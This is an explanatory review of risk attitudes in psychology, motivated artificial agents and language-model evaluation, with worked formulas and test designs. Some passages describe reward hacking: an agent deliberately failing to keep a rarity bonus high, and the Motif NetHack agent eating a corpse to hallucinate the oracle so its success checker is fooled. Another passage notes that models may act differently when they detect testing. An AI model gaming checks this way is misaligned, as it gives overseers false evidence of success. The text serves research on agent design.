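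Later evidence is mixed. People with a strong motive to succeed often prefer harder tasks than the model predicts. Atkinson had already found that their preference peaked at a success rate of about one in three. He suggested that a strong motive makes people overestimate their chances, so that one in three feels like one in two. Petrovsky (2022), in *Risk-Taking as Designed by Lefebvre*, puts the usual choice at a success rate between 0.3 and 0.4 and describes tests of the prediction about failure-avoiders as ambiguous. His alternative model, with the same three variables, gives 0.38, though he proposed it to explain results already known.

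In *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics of Task Difficulty Choices*, Slade and Rush (1991) found no sign of the predicted difference in first choices. They asked 126 students to watch simulated aircraft dials and respond quickly to abnormal readings. The students chose among five levels of difficulty, with time limits set individually so that each student had an even chance of success at the middle level. The average first choice was 2.73 out of 5 both for students whose motive to succeed ranked above their fear of failure and for those with the opposite ranking. The full distributions of first choices did not differ either, which matters because equal averages could hide a mixture of very easy and very hard choices. Over 13 choices, both groups moved to harder levels, and the success-motivated students moved faster.

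Two other results fit the theory better. Course slides from the Personality Project summarise an experiment by the psychologist Norman Feather on persistence after failure. Among people with a strong achievement motive, 6 of 8 persisted at a task they thought was easy and 2 of 9 at one they thought was nearly impossible. Among those with a weak motive, 3 of 9 persisted at the easy task and 6 of 8 at the hard one. The model predicts this reversal because repeated failure lowers the perceived chance of success, which moves an easy task towards p = 0.5 and a hard one further from it. In *Risk Taking and Performance in Relation to Achievement Related Motives*, success-oriented participants chose more moderate goals than failure-avoiders when they competed with peers, but not when adults evaluated them, so the effect of the motives may depend on the social setting.

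### Building the preference into an agent

A designer can use a formula like Atkinson's whether or not it describes people. Its main drawback is that the peak always sits at p = 0.5. Kathryn Merrick and Kamran Shafi, computer scientists at the University of New South Wales, replaced it with two sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that rise from zero to a plateau. One stands for approaching success and the other, which the agent subtracts, for avoiding failure. Arukgoda, Lakshika and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Agents Inspired by Human Motivation Psychology for Teamwork in Hazardous Environments*, set out the equation, which in terms of the success rate is

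pull = S/(1 + exp(−ρ₊(p − M₊))) − S/(1 + exp(−ρ₋(p − M₋))).

S is the strength of the motive. Approach switches on around p = M₊ and avoidance around p = M₋, and the two values of ρ set how sharply each one does so. With S = 1, both ρ at 20, M₊ = 0.3 and M₋ = 0.7, the pull peaks at 0.96 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.02 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Moving the turning points to 0.1 and 0.3 moves the peak to p = 0.2. A designer can therefore set the difficulty that the agent prefers by choosing the turning points.

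Merrick tested such agents in a simulated ring toss in which they knew their chance of success at every distance. She created agents for each of the four human groups, drawing their parameters at random from a range for that group. The agents' choices were within 8 percentage points of the human figures in all 12 cells of the table, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Agents that used Atkinson's formula all chose the middle range.

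This is weaker support for the sigmoid model than it seems. Merrick gave every agent that used Atkinson's formula a stronger motive to succeed than to avoid failure, so their motivation had to peak at a 0.5 chance of success. The comparison therefore didn't test Atkinson's prediction for failure-avoiders. The sigmoid agents had separate ranges for four parameters in each of four groups, while the table of human results has only eight independent percentages, since each row adds up to 100%. A model this flexible could match the table without describing how people choose.

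Merrick and Shafi's agents can also have two other motives from psychology, affiliation and power. Achievement-motivated agents prefer goals of moderate difficulty, affiliation-motivated agents prefer safe goals, and power-motivated agents prefer goals with a low chance of success. The last two preferences have little to do with risk itself. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, explain that people who value good relationships may choose easy goals to avoid public competition. Power-motivated people want large rewards, which are usually hard to get, and seem not to care about the odds. An experimenter could test whether an agent wants large rewards or prefers low odds by offering it a large reward at good odds, which it would take only if it wants large rewards.

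### The same motives in games and fires

In their game-theoretic version, Merrick and Shafi give each agent a favourite payoff. The agent values any other payoff at the largest payoff in the game minus the distance from its favourite. They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 1 for cooperating with a defector. The agents then value these outcomes as follows:

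| Agent (favourite payoff) | Payoff of 4 | Payoff of 3 | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (4) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Achievement (3.2) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Affiliation (1.2) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The power agent does best by defecting, whatever the other player does. The achievement agent does best by matching the other player, and the affiliation agent does best by always cooperating. Merrick and Shafi simulated 100 pairs of agents over 30 games. Pairs of power agents settled on defection and pairs of affiliation agents on cooperation, while pairs of achievement agents could settle on either, depending on how they started.

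Merrick and Shafi compare this with an older experiment on people. When both players had cooperated in the first round, achievement-motivated pairs went on to cooperate in 46.8% of rounds and power-motivated pairs in 9.4%. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but Merrick and Shafi did not fit it to these figures. They also consider the affiliation case less informative about people.

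The table also implies how each agent treats gambles. Given a choice between a sure 3 and a coin toss between 2 and 4, the achievement agent values the sure payoff at 3.8 and the toss at 3.0, so it is risk-averse here. The power agent values both at 3, so it is risk-neutral, although a power agent in the earlier model prefers long shots. A designer therefore has to work out an agent's risk attitude from the formula, because a label such as "power-motivated" does not determine it.

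Arukgoda and colleagues tested the three motives in teams of 12 simulated firefighters. The teams worked in a village, a 20 × 20 grid of houses and trees, where fire spread to neighbouring cells with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Each goal had a score, from 1 for protecting a slow-burning tree to 13 for putting out a burning house. Power agents favoured high-scoring goals and working alone, achievement agents favoured moderate-scoring goals with one or two others nearby, and affiliation agents favoured low-scoring goals with others nearby. An agent could set its motive aside to put out a fire in the next cell or, when the task required teamwork, to help a colleague.

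The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each of 28 mixes of agents and measured how much of the village survived. When the fire spread slowly, teams of only affiliation agents saved the most. When it spread fast and houses and trees needed two agents each, the best teams had more achievement agents and some power agents. When agents could work alone, the best teams combined power and achievement agents.

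These results are weak evidence about risk attitude itself. Each motive combines a preference about goals with a preference about company, so either could explain why a team did well. The researchers also chose the goal scores for demonstration, and each score reflects both how dangerous a goal is and how much it matters. The teams' finishing times were also close. With a spreading probability of 0.3 and compulsory teamwork, they ranged from about 85 to 88 steps.

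In all these studies, the designers wrote the attitude into the agents. The firefighters, for example, followed rules, and Arukgoda and colleagues leave learning agents to future work. The simulations show what happens when an agent prefers moderately difficult goals or long shots. They are much weaker evidence that training with an achievement reward would produce such a preference.

### Fixed, one-off and rarity-scaled rewards

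For an agent that does learn from reward, the preferred difficulty depends on how the reward varies with the success rate. Suppose an agent can attempt goals with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its average reward per attempt is p times the reward for a success:

| Reward for a success | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | Goal favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Easy, every time |
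| 1 for the first success only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Easy, then middling, then hard |
| 1 − p | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | Middling |
| −log₂ p | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Middling |
| 1/p | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1/p² | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | Hard |

With a fixed reward, the agent repeats the easy goal forever. If each goal is rewarded only once, it needs about three attempts on average to succeed at the easy and middling goals, and then it attempts the hard one because no other goal is worth trying, even though it has no preference for difficulty.

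The last four rows all scale the reward by rarity, yet they favour different goals. The reward 1 − p is Atkinson's value of success without the cost of failure. The logarithmic reward measures how surprising a success is, and its average peaks at p = 0.37, which happens to be in the range that Petrovsky reports for people. With 1/p, the agent faces lotteries with equal averages and very different spreads, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. **Making hard goals worth more does not make an agent prefer them unless the reward grows faster than 1/p.**

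Rarity also depends on whose success rate the designer uses. If p comes from the agent's own recent attempts and the reward is 1 − p, an agent that always succeeds soon earns nothing. One that fails on purpose half the time earns an average of 0.25 per attempt, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to keep failing. (Atkinson remarks that a failure-avoider who succeeds at a very hard task might almost do better to fail deliberately, to keep the next attempt from becoming more threatening.) If p comes from other players, the agent can repeatedly collect a high reward for a goal that is hard for them but easy for itself. A goal that others reach 10% of the time and the agent reaches 90% of the time earns it an average of 0.81 per attempt, indefinitely. Giving the rarity-scaled reward only once removes both problems.

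The choice between fixed and one-off rewards also affects how much risk the agent accepts. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can repeat the easy goal at a fixed reward expects a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so a 1% chance of ending the episode lowers that return by 0.9. An agent with a one-off reward and only the hard goal left expects a return of about 0.92, and the same danger lowers it by about 0.009. The second agent would accept risks about a hundred times greater for the same gain because it has less future reward to lose.

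### A language model as the judge of achievements

In a complex game, a designer may not be able to list the achievements in advance. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, let a language model judge them instead. They worked with NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon whose deeper levels hold more dangerous monsters. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message about something that has happened, such as a door opening. Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of messages from recorded games to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was better. They then trained a smaller network to turn these preferences into a score for any message. The agent's bonus was

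score / Nᵏ,

or zero if the score was below a threshold. N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and k sets how fast the bonus fades. With k = 0 the agent would earn the same amount each time, and with a very large k it would in effect earn a one-off reward in each game.

An agent trained only on this bonus achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score, and an agent trained on both did better still. The three also treated danger differently. The score-only agent, which earned points for new levels and gold, hurried deeper into the dungeon before it was strong enough to survive there. The bonus-only agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent with both rewards died sooner than the bonus-only agent but went deeper and fought better than the score-only one.

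Klissarov and colleagues describe the bonus-only agent's behaviour as tailored for survival, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agent was risk-averse about its reward. Living longer brings more messages and so more bonus, and an agent that fights well can survive without avoiding danger. Nobody measured a risk premium for this agent or for the skull-jumping agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

Combining the rewards went wrong in a task where the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking, even though the monster might attack first. If the agent lived long enough,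 it hallucinated that the monster was the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

An agent trained only on the 50-point reward did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the agent learned skills from the bonus that it could use to exploit the other reward. They call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour together. The agent trained on both rewards is hard to call bold or cautious, since it stayed on the safest level and then stood passively next to a monster that could kill it. When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, it still found the oracle, though less often.

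The instructions to the language model strongly affected which dangers the agent sought. Asking Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat led to 150% more kills than a prompt with no guidance, and asking it to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold. Less predictably, a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning in the oracle task produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore can't predict the agent's attitude from the prompt alone, and has to examine the agent after training it on the combined reward.

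## Measuring a language model's attitude to gambles

A tester can measure a language model's attitude to a gamble by offering it a choice between the gamble and each of a series of rising sure amounts. The amount at which the model switches to the sure option is the certainty equivalent. The method comes from experimental economics but needs some changes for language models, which often choose whichever option comes first and treat small gambles as arithmetic problems.

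### Writing and running a price list

The tester chooses a scale, such as dollars or game points, and decides whose money is at stake. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, wrote each choice as a request for advice, in which a user has two ways to receive money and asks which to pick. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, told models to choose the investment portfolio they preferred. A model may be more careful with a user's savings than with points in a game, so the prompt should match the job the model will do. The tester should also specify whether the gamble is offered once or many times. Claude Opus 5 advised against one gamble partly because the user could not repeat it often enough for the average to matter.

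The next step is to write the price list, which pairs one gamble with a series of sure amounts. People usually see the whole list and mark the row where they would switch from the gamble to the sure amount. A language model can get each row in a separate prompt, so that it can't look at the other rows to make its answers consistent. The amounts should extend well beyond the gamble's expected value, because a risk-seeking model would switch above it. One of Fish and colleagues' lists set a 50% chance of $1,000 against sure amounts that stopped at $500, so it couldn't show where such a model would switch.

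The size of the stakes also affects the results. Fish and colleagues used three lists with a prize of $10, and 14 of the 29 models in their main analysis scored exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. The models often treated these choices as mathematics problems with a correct answer. Differences between models appeared only when the stakes reached about $1,000.

The neutral score on the small lists was not quite zero. It was a premium of 1.7% of the prize, probably because of the $1 gaps between rows. On the list for a 50% chance of $10, a neutral agent is indifferent at $5. If it takes the sure $5, and the tester places the switch halfway between $4 and $5, it appears to have a premium of 50 cents, or 5% of the prize. The other two lists give zero, and the average is 1.7%. A premium of half a gap or less is therefore no evidence of risk aversion. (Fish and colleagues subtract the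 expected value from the certainty equivalent, so their published scores have the opposite sign.)

The tester should then swap the order of the options in half of the trials. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between identical portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would choose each label half the time, but several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, put nearly all their probability on one label. This bias affects choices most when two options are almost equally good, as they are around the switch.

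The tester also needs to repeat each row. Fish and colleagues asked most questions ten times, and 30 times for gambles with a 1% chance of winning. Repeats are informative only if the model's answers can vary. At a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, 20 repeats are effectively one observation. If the model's weights are public, the tester can read its probability for each option and needs only one run in each order.

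Finally, the tester screens out models whose answers mean little. Fish and colleagues required at least 95% accuracy on questions about risk, such as computing an expected utility. They also measured how far each model's answers were from a single switch, and set similar consistency limits for their other tests. Only 29 of 54 models passed all the checks. More capable models were more consistent, so the published results describe the more capable models on the market.

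### A worked list

Suppose a model chooses between a 50% chance of $100 and seven sure amounts, 20 times each. (A real test might need a larger prize, but the calculation would be the same.)

| Sure amount | Chose the gamble when it came first | Chose the gamble when it came second | Share over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| $20 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% |
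| $30 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 75% |
| $40 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 45% |
| $50 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 15% |
| $60 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| $70 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

No single row marks the switch, so the tester fits an S-shaped curve to the shares. The best-fitting logistic curve is

P(gamble) = 1/(1 + exp(−(6.42 − 0.169s))),

where s is the sure amount. The probability is one half when 6.42 − 0.169s = 0, which gives s = $38. The expected value is $50, so the risk premium is $12.

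You can check this by hand. The shares in the last column add up to 3.3. Multiplying that by the $10 gap between rows gives $33, and adding $5 (the first amount minus half a gap) gives $38 again. This works because the shares start at 100% and end at 0%.

The same calculation for each order separately gives $44 when the gamble comes first and $32 when it comes second. A tester who used only one order would have reported a premium of either $6 or $18.

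For the error, take p(1 − p) for each share p. These add up to 0.61, and the standard error of the switch is

10 × √(0.61/20) ≈ $1.7.

Applying the delta method to the fitted curve, as Buchanan and Foster do for a ratio of the same form, gives the same standard error of $1.7. The 95% interval runs from about $35 to $41, and the premium is clearly above zero. But this interval covers only the randomness in answers to one prompt. If the model switched at $30 under a second wording and $47 under a third, the variation between wordings would matter much more than the standard error.

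### When to fit a utility curve

A single switch can't determine the shape of a utility curve, because any curve with one adjustable number can be made to fit it. Under the CARA formula from earlier, a switch at $38 implies a coefficient of about 0.01 per dollar, with a 95% range of roughly 0.007 to 0.013. The same coefficient predicts a switch at $69 for a 50% chance of $1,000. If the model actually switches near $380, CARA is the wrong curve, even if the model's answers were consistent within each list. A tester therefore needs several lists, with different prizes and odds, before fitting a curve.

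The choices should also pass some basic checks. Buchanan and Foster's models always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They seldom chose in circles, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But when the researchers added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to both of the others, the odds between the original two changed in every model, which should not happen. So a model's ranking of options may be more trustworthy than the strength of its preferences.

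Buchanan and Foster went on to fit the utility function

mean return − β × (variance + mean return²),

and found that all 12 models were risk-averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. Consider a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The lowest β makes it as good as a sure return of about 7%, and the highest makes it as bad as a sure loss of about 1.4%. (These figures stretch the curves beyond the data, since no portfolio in the study was riskless.) The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the estimates describe snap choices.

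### Surveys, lotteries and real dilemmas

Even a carefully measured premium may be a poor predictor of what the model does elsewhere. Fish and colleagues tested this by giving eight measures of risk attitude to 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026.

Two of the measures were surveys. The shorter one had 30 questions, such as how likely the respondent would be to take a skydiving class. Two more were sets of price lists, one with small prizes and one with large. The last four used dilemmas in ordinary language, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. Fish and colleagues took 26 dilemmas from records of real conversations with chatbots and collected 508 from people in their own experiment. For each set, the models wrote advice in one test and rated a bolder answer against a more cautious one in the other. Another language model judged which of each pair of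 written replies was riskier.

The researchers also gave the shorter survey and the small price lists to 547 people. Of these, 254 each described two dilemmas from their own lives and rated answers to them, and the other 293 wrote advice on those dilemmas. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of being paid according to one of their price-list choices.

| Measure | Predicts which advice the subject prefers | Predicts how risky the subject's own advice is |
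|---|---|---|
| Survey, language models | Yes | Yes |
| Price lists, language models | No | No |
| Survey, people | Yes | No |
| Price lists, people | No | No |

Survey scores explained about 28% of the variation in which advice the models preferred, compared with less than 2% for people. The scores were only modestly related to the models' own advice. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often, and the models' scores spanned only 1.3 points. The survey can therefore help to rank models but can't predict a particular reply. Models from the same company also tended to score alike, so the 29 models provide less evidence than 29 independent ones would. At the lowest reasoning setting, survey scores no longer detectably predicted how risky the written advice was.

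Other checks support the main result. Replacing the judge with either of two other models hardly changed the ranking. The survey score of the person who wrote a dilemma had no detectable effect on the advice, so the models do not seem to have been matching that person's taste for risk. Five newer models that passed the screening fell roughly where the survey predicted.

Results from the surveys and price lists differed most for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 gave whitewater rafting at high water a 5 out of 7, which is fairly adventurous, but advised taking a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 was bold in both tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was cautious in both. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey answers reflect openness to experience, while its lottery choices reflect caution about money. That can't be the whole explanation,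 because they got similar results using only the survey's financial questions.

A tester should choose the test that most resembles the decision the model will make. A price list suits an agent that chooses between options with stated odds, and it is the only one of these tests that gives a risk premium in dollars. Realistic dilemmas are better for a model that advises people, and a survey is a quick first screen. An agent trained with a bonus in some environment should be tested on gambles in that environment, using the environment's own scale of points.

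### Separating perceived danger from the decision

A model may turn down a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it overestimates the danger. Price lists avoid this problem by stating the odds, but most real decisions come without stated odds. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the model in each trial to rate the danger from 0 to 100 and to make a decision. They sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive.

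Suppose two models both make a decision in category 2, but one rated the danger at 80 and the other at 30. The second model is more cautious, since it acted just as carefully in a situation it rated as much safer.

For each model, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the expected decision E(x) at each level of perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attitude score is the area under the curve,

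∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

which lies between 1 and 5. If a model's expected decision falls in a straight line from 4 when it sees no danger to 2 when it sees the greatest danger, its score is 3. A model whose line falls from 3 to 1 scores 2 and is more cautious. Both lines are equally steep, so the two models respond equally strongly to danger but have different attitudes.

Six models and 100 people did three tasks:

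- In the drone task, they steered through a grid while a hidden wind pushed the drone off course. Decisions counted as cautious if they spent more moves correcting the drift and fewer moving forward.
- In the triage task, they watched a patient's vital signs change and assigned a level of urgency. The scoring penalised too little urgency more heavily than too much.
- In the investment task, they divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. The share in the most volatile asset was the main measure of risk-taking.

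Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the triage and investment rankings agreed perfectly, but the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33.

Grok 4 was also less consistent within tasks, so its position in that ranking is less certain. In triage, only 66% of its decisions matched its most common decision at a similar level of perceived danger, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 only after seeing the results, so the perfect agreement among the other five models is encouraging but needs testing on more models.

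Factors other than attitude to risk can still affect the scores. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, so a bad flight could have raised the rating. In the triage task, the uneven penalties give even a risk-neutral agent a reason to choose a more urgent level. The scores are therefore better for comparing models on the same task than for deciding whether any one model is risk-averse in the economic sense.

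### Balloons, cards and poker

In some tests, risk builds up over a series of choices. In the balloon task, each pump adds to the player's winnings, but the balloon may burst and wipe them out. The player can stop and collect at any time. If the balloon is equally likely to burst on any of ten pumps and each pump is worth $1, a player who plans k pumps earns k × (1 − k/10) on average, which is highest at five pumps.

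A player who stops after three pumps may be risk-averse, but a risk-neutral player would also stop after three or four if it wrongly believed that each pump had a 25% chance of bursting the balloon. In the usual version of the task, players aren't told the odds, so when they stop depends on their attitude to risk, their guesses about the odds, their response to ambiguity and how they learn from earlier balloons.

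Language models once did very badly at this task. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave it to 35 models in *CogBench*, as one of seven psychology experiments. The models tended either to take no risk or to risk everything every time. Two versions of Llama 2 got the same score while behaving in opposite ways. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had trouble understanding the risk, which is a more likely explanation than extreme attitudes to it. The models are now old and were run at temperature zero, but the result shows why a tester should check that a model understands the task before measuring its attitude to risk.

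In the Columbia card task, the experimenter can tell the player the odds. The player turns over cards one at a time, collecting a small gain for most cards, until a losing card ends the round. With 32 cards, three of them losing, a gain of $10 and a loss of $50, turning the next card is profitable on average until the player has turned 14. At that point 15 winning and three losing cards remain, so the expected value of turning another is zero. A model that stops at ten is giving up expected winnings to avoid risk, unless it has miscalculated.

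Another weakness of the card task is that taking more risk always means choosing a larger number. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four small open models, using patterns extracted from instructions such as one to take maximum risks. This made the models take more risks in the card and balloon tasks. When they removed cues about quantity, wording and answer format from the patterns, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues. The models may therefore have been largely choosing bigger numbers. A tester could check for this by asking the player how many cards to leave face down, so that a bigger number means less risk.

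Poker is closer to real work because players must act on incomplete information against opponents. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em and recorded how often each model voluntarily entered a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. When six copies of the same model played each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. These differences were larger than each model's variation between sessions.

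Most models also entered fewer hands when Rong and colleagues raised the big blind, a compulsory bet, from 10 chips to as many as 200 but left every player with 1,000 chips. Gemini hardly changed. At tables of six different models, GPT-5.4 played even more aggressively and won 31% of hands, while Gemini played even more cautiously and won 8%.

Those results show how hard it is to infer a model's attitude to risk from how it plays poker. Entering many hands may be the best strategy against opponents who fold too often, and folding is not a safe alternative, because the compulsory bets use up a passive player's chips. How often a model enters also depends on how well it judges its cards and whether it expects a bluff to work. Its play may indicate how it would behave in similar contests, but it does not give a certainty equivalent.

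### What a model says and what it does

The easiest test is to ask the model whether it takes risks. Jan Betley and colleagues provided some support for this in 2025, when they found that fine-tuning models on risky choices can lead them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. But this doesn't establish that behaviour and self-description always change together, or that a change in self-description indicates a change in behaviour.

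Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They applied each pattern while the model answered questionnaires and again while it played the balloon and card tasks. They used random patterns as a control.

- Patterns built from descriptions of personality, such as thrill-seeking, clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests. They changed behaviour in none of 40.
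- Patterns built from the model's own choices in a task changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports.
- Patterns built from instructions to take or avoid risk often changed both, though the effect on behaviour came mostly from cues such as quantity.

The researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk, or the reverse, by combining a pattern that affected self-reports with one that affected behaviour. This worked 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Patterns built from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so even the balloon and card tasks seem to depend on largely different things inside these models.

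This may seem to conflict with Fish and colleagues' finding that surveys predict advice. But advice is also something a model says, so it may be more like a questionnaire answer than a choice to turn over a card. The studies also differ in design, since Fish and colleagues compared finished models with each other, while Kocielnik and colleagues artificially changed the insides of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured single decisions. In larger models, questionnaire answers and decisions may be more closely connected. For now, a questionnaire is weak evidence about what an agent will do, especially after a change in training that could have affected only how the model talks.

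More general research on introspection also suggests caution. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Models can therefore sometimes report on their internal states, but not reliably. The experiment did not involve attitudes to risk.

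Real choices can mislead too, if the test is much simpler than the situation of interest. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 direct tests of how much weight they put on other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, then had them play three games in which these competed with their own earnings. The models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the direct tests but almost none in the games, where they usually gave the environment less weight as well.

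A model might contribute little to a shared fund because it is selfish, because it looks only one round ahead, or because it sometimes answers at random. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the models' preferences together with their short-sightedness and randomness. The behavioural models they fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others, but those fitted to the direct tests consistently underestimated the player's earnings. The study did not measure risk attitude, but a price list is a direct test of the same kind, so its result may not hold in a long task with competing goals.

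### Signs of a bad measurement

Many problems show up in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The switch moves when the options change places | Position bias | Use both orders equally and report each result |
| The switch is at the expected value on every small list | The model is solving a mathematics problem | Raise the stakes or use a realistic decision |
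| The model takes a sure $0 over a chance of $100, or the chance over a sure $100 | It misread the prompt or is choosing at random | Exclude the model and report the exclusion |
| The model never switches | The list is too short, or the model follows a fixed rule | Extend the list and read the model's reasons |
| Every repeat gives the same answer | The temperature is zero, or the amounts are too far from the switch | Use the normal temperature and add rows near the switch |
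| A new wording moves the switch by more than the standard error | The error estimate covers only one prompt | Test several wordings and report the spread |
| The result changes with the amount of reasoning | The test is partly measuring calculation | Fix the reasoning setting at the one the model will use |

In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on replies other than the permitted letters. If a tester drops such replies, the results cover only the cases in which the model gave one of the permitted letters, and these may not be typical.

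Fish and colleagues point out that the standard risk survey is almost certainly in the models' training data, and that a model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. If a model's output names the survey or mentions being tested, the tester should rewrite the questions as ordinary tasks and see whether the answers change.

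## Measuring how a language model treats unknown odds and hard tasks

A price list can miss the changes that intrinsic rewards are most likely to cause. If a prompt states that a gamble pays $100 half the time, the model can't learn more about the odds or improve them with practice, so bonuses for information and progress favour neither the gamble nor the sure payment. Training with such rewards could change how a model acts when it doesn't know the odds, or how hard a task it chooses, without changing its certainty equivalent, so each of these two behaviours needs its own test.

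### A test with unknown odds

Suppose a model can play one of two slot machines, each of which pays $10 for a win. Machine A has paid out on 50 of its last 100 plays, and machine B on 1 of its last 2. The prompt also includes the fact that the maker builds equal numbers of machines at every win rate from 0% to 100%. Given this information, both machines have a 50% chance of paying out next time, but there is much less evidence about B.

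The sentence about the maker matters because two plays are weak evidence. A model that assumed machines pay out a quarter of the time on average might put A's chance at 49% and B's at 33%. It would then avoid B even if it didn't dislike unknown odds.

The tester next varies the number of plays left. With one play left, either machine is worth $5, and the model can't use anything it learns. With two plays left, the model should start with B. If it wins, B's estimated chance rises to 60%, so it should stay. If it loses, the estimate falls to 40%, so it should move to A. The second play is then worth $5.50 on average, for a total of $10.50. Starting with A gives a total of only about $10.02, because one more result hardly changes an estimate based on 100.

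A model that picks B more often when more plays remain may therefore be doing so only to win more money. If it still prefers B with one play left, the preference is for either information or unknown odds for their own sake. To tell which, the tester can repeat the single play without showing the result. A preference for information should then no longer favor B, since the play would reveal nothing. To measure the preference in money, the tester can raise A's prize until the model switches, as in a price list. If it switches at $11, it was willing to give up 50 cents on average to play B.

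Random switching can look like exploration, so the tester also needs pairs of machines with equal evidence but different averages, such as 60 wins in 100 against 40 in 100. With one play left, there is no good reason to choose the worse machine.

| Model's behaviour | Plays B, one play left | Plays B first, many plays left | Plays the worse machine, one play left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises winnings | Indifferent | Nearly always | Never |
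| Also likes information | More than half the time | Nearly always | Never |
| Dislikes unknown odds | Less than half the time | Less often than a model that maximises winnings | Never |
| Chooses at random | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |

A model that always picks the first machine in the prompt would also match the bottom row on average, so the tester should report each order separately.

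### Models that settle on one option

A simpler test starts the model with no evidence and lets it gather its own. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told three models to look for gold by choosing between planet X and planet Y 100 times. They ran 200 of these games for each model in each setting.

When both planets gave gold 25% of the time, the models usually stuck to one of them. At temperature zero, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its visits to a single planet in 97% of games, Gemini 2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. Averaging across games can hide this pattern. At temperature 1, DeepSeek visited each planet half the time overall, but only because it settled on different planets in different games. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices much more evenly within each game.

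The models rarely switched after a visit that found nothing. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of such visits, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. This is the opposite of the hot stove effect described earlier.

The habit did little harm when planet X gave gold 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. At temperature zero, all three models chose X on at least 95% of visits. GPT-4.1 found gold about 73 times in 100 and Gemini 74, compared with 75 for an agent that always chose X. But the models almost always visited X first, so the experiment does not show how long they would have stayed on Y if they had started there.

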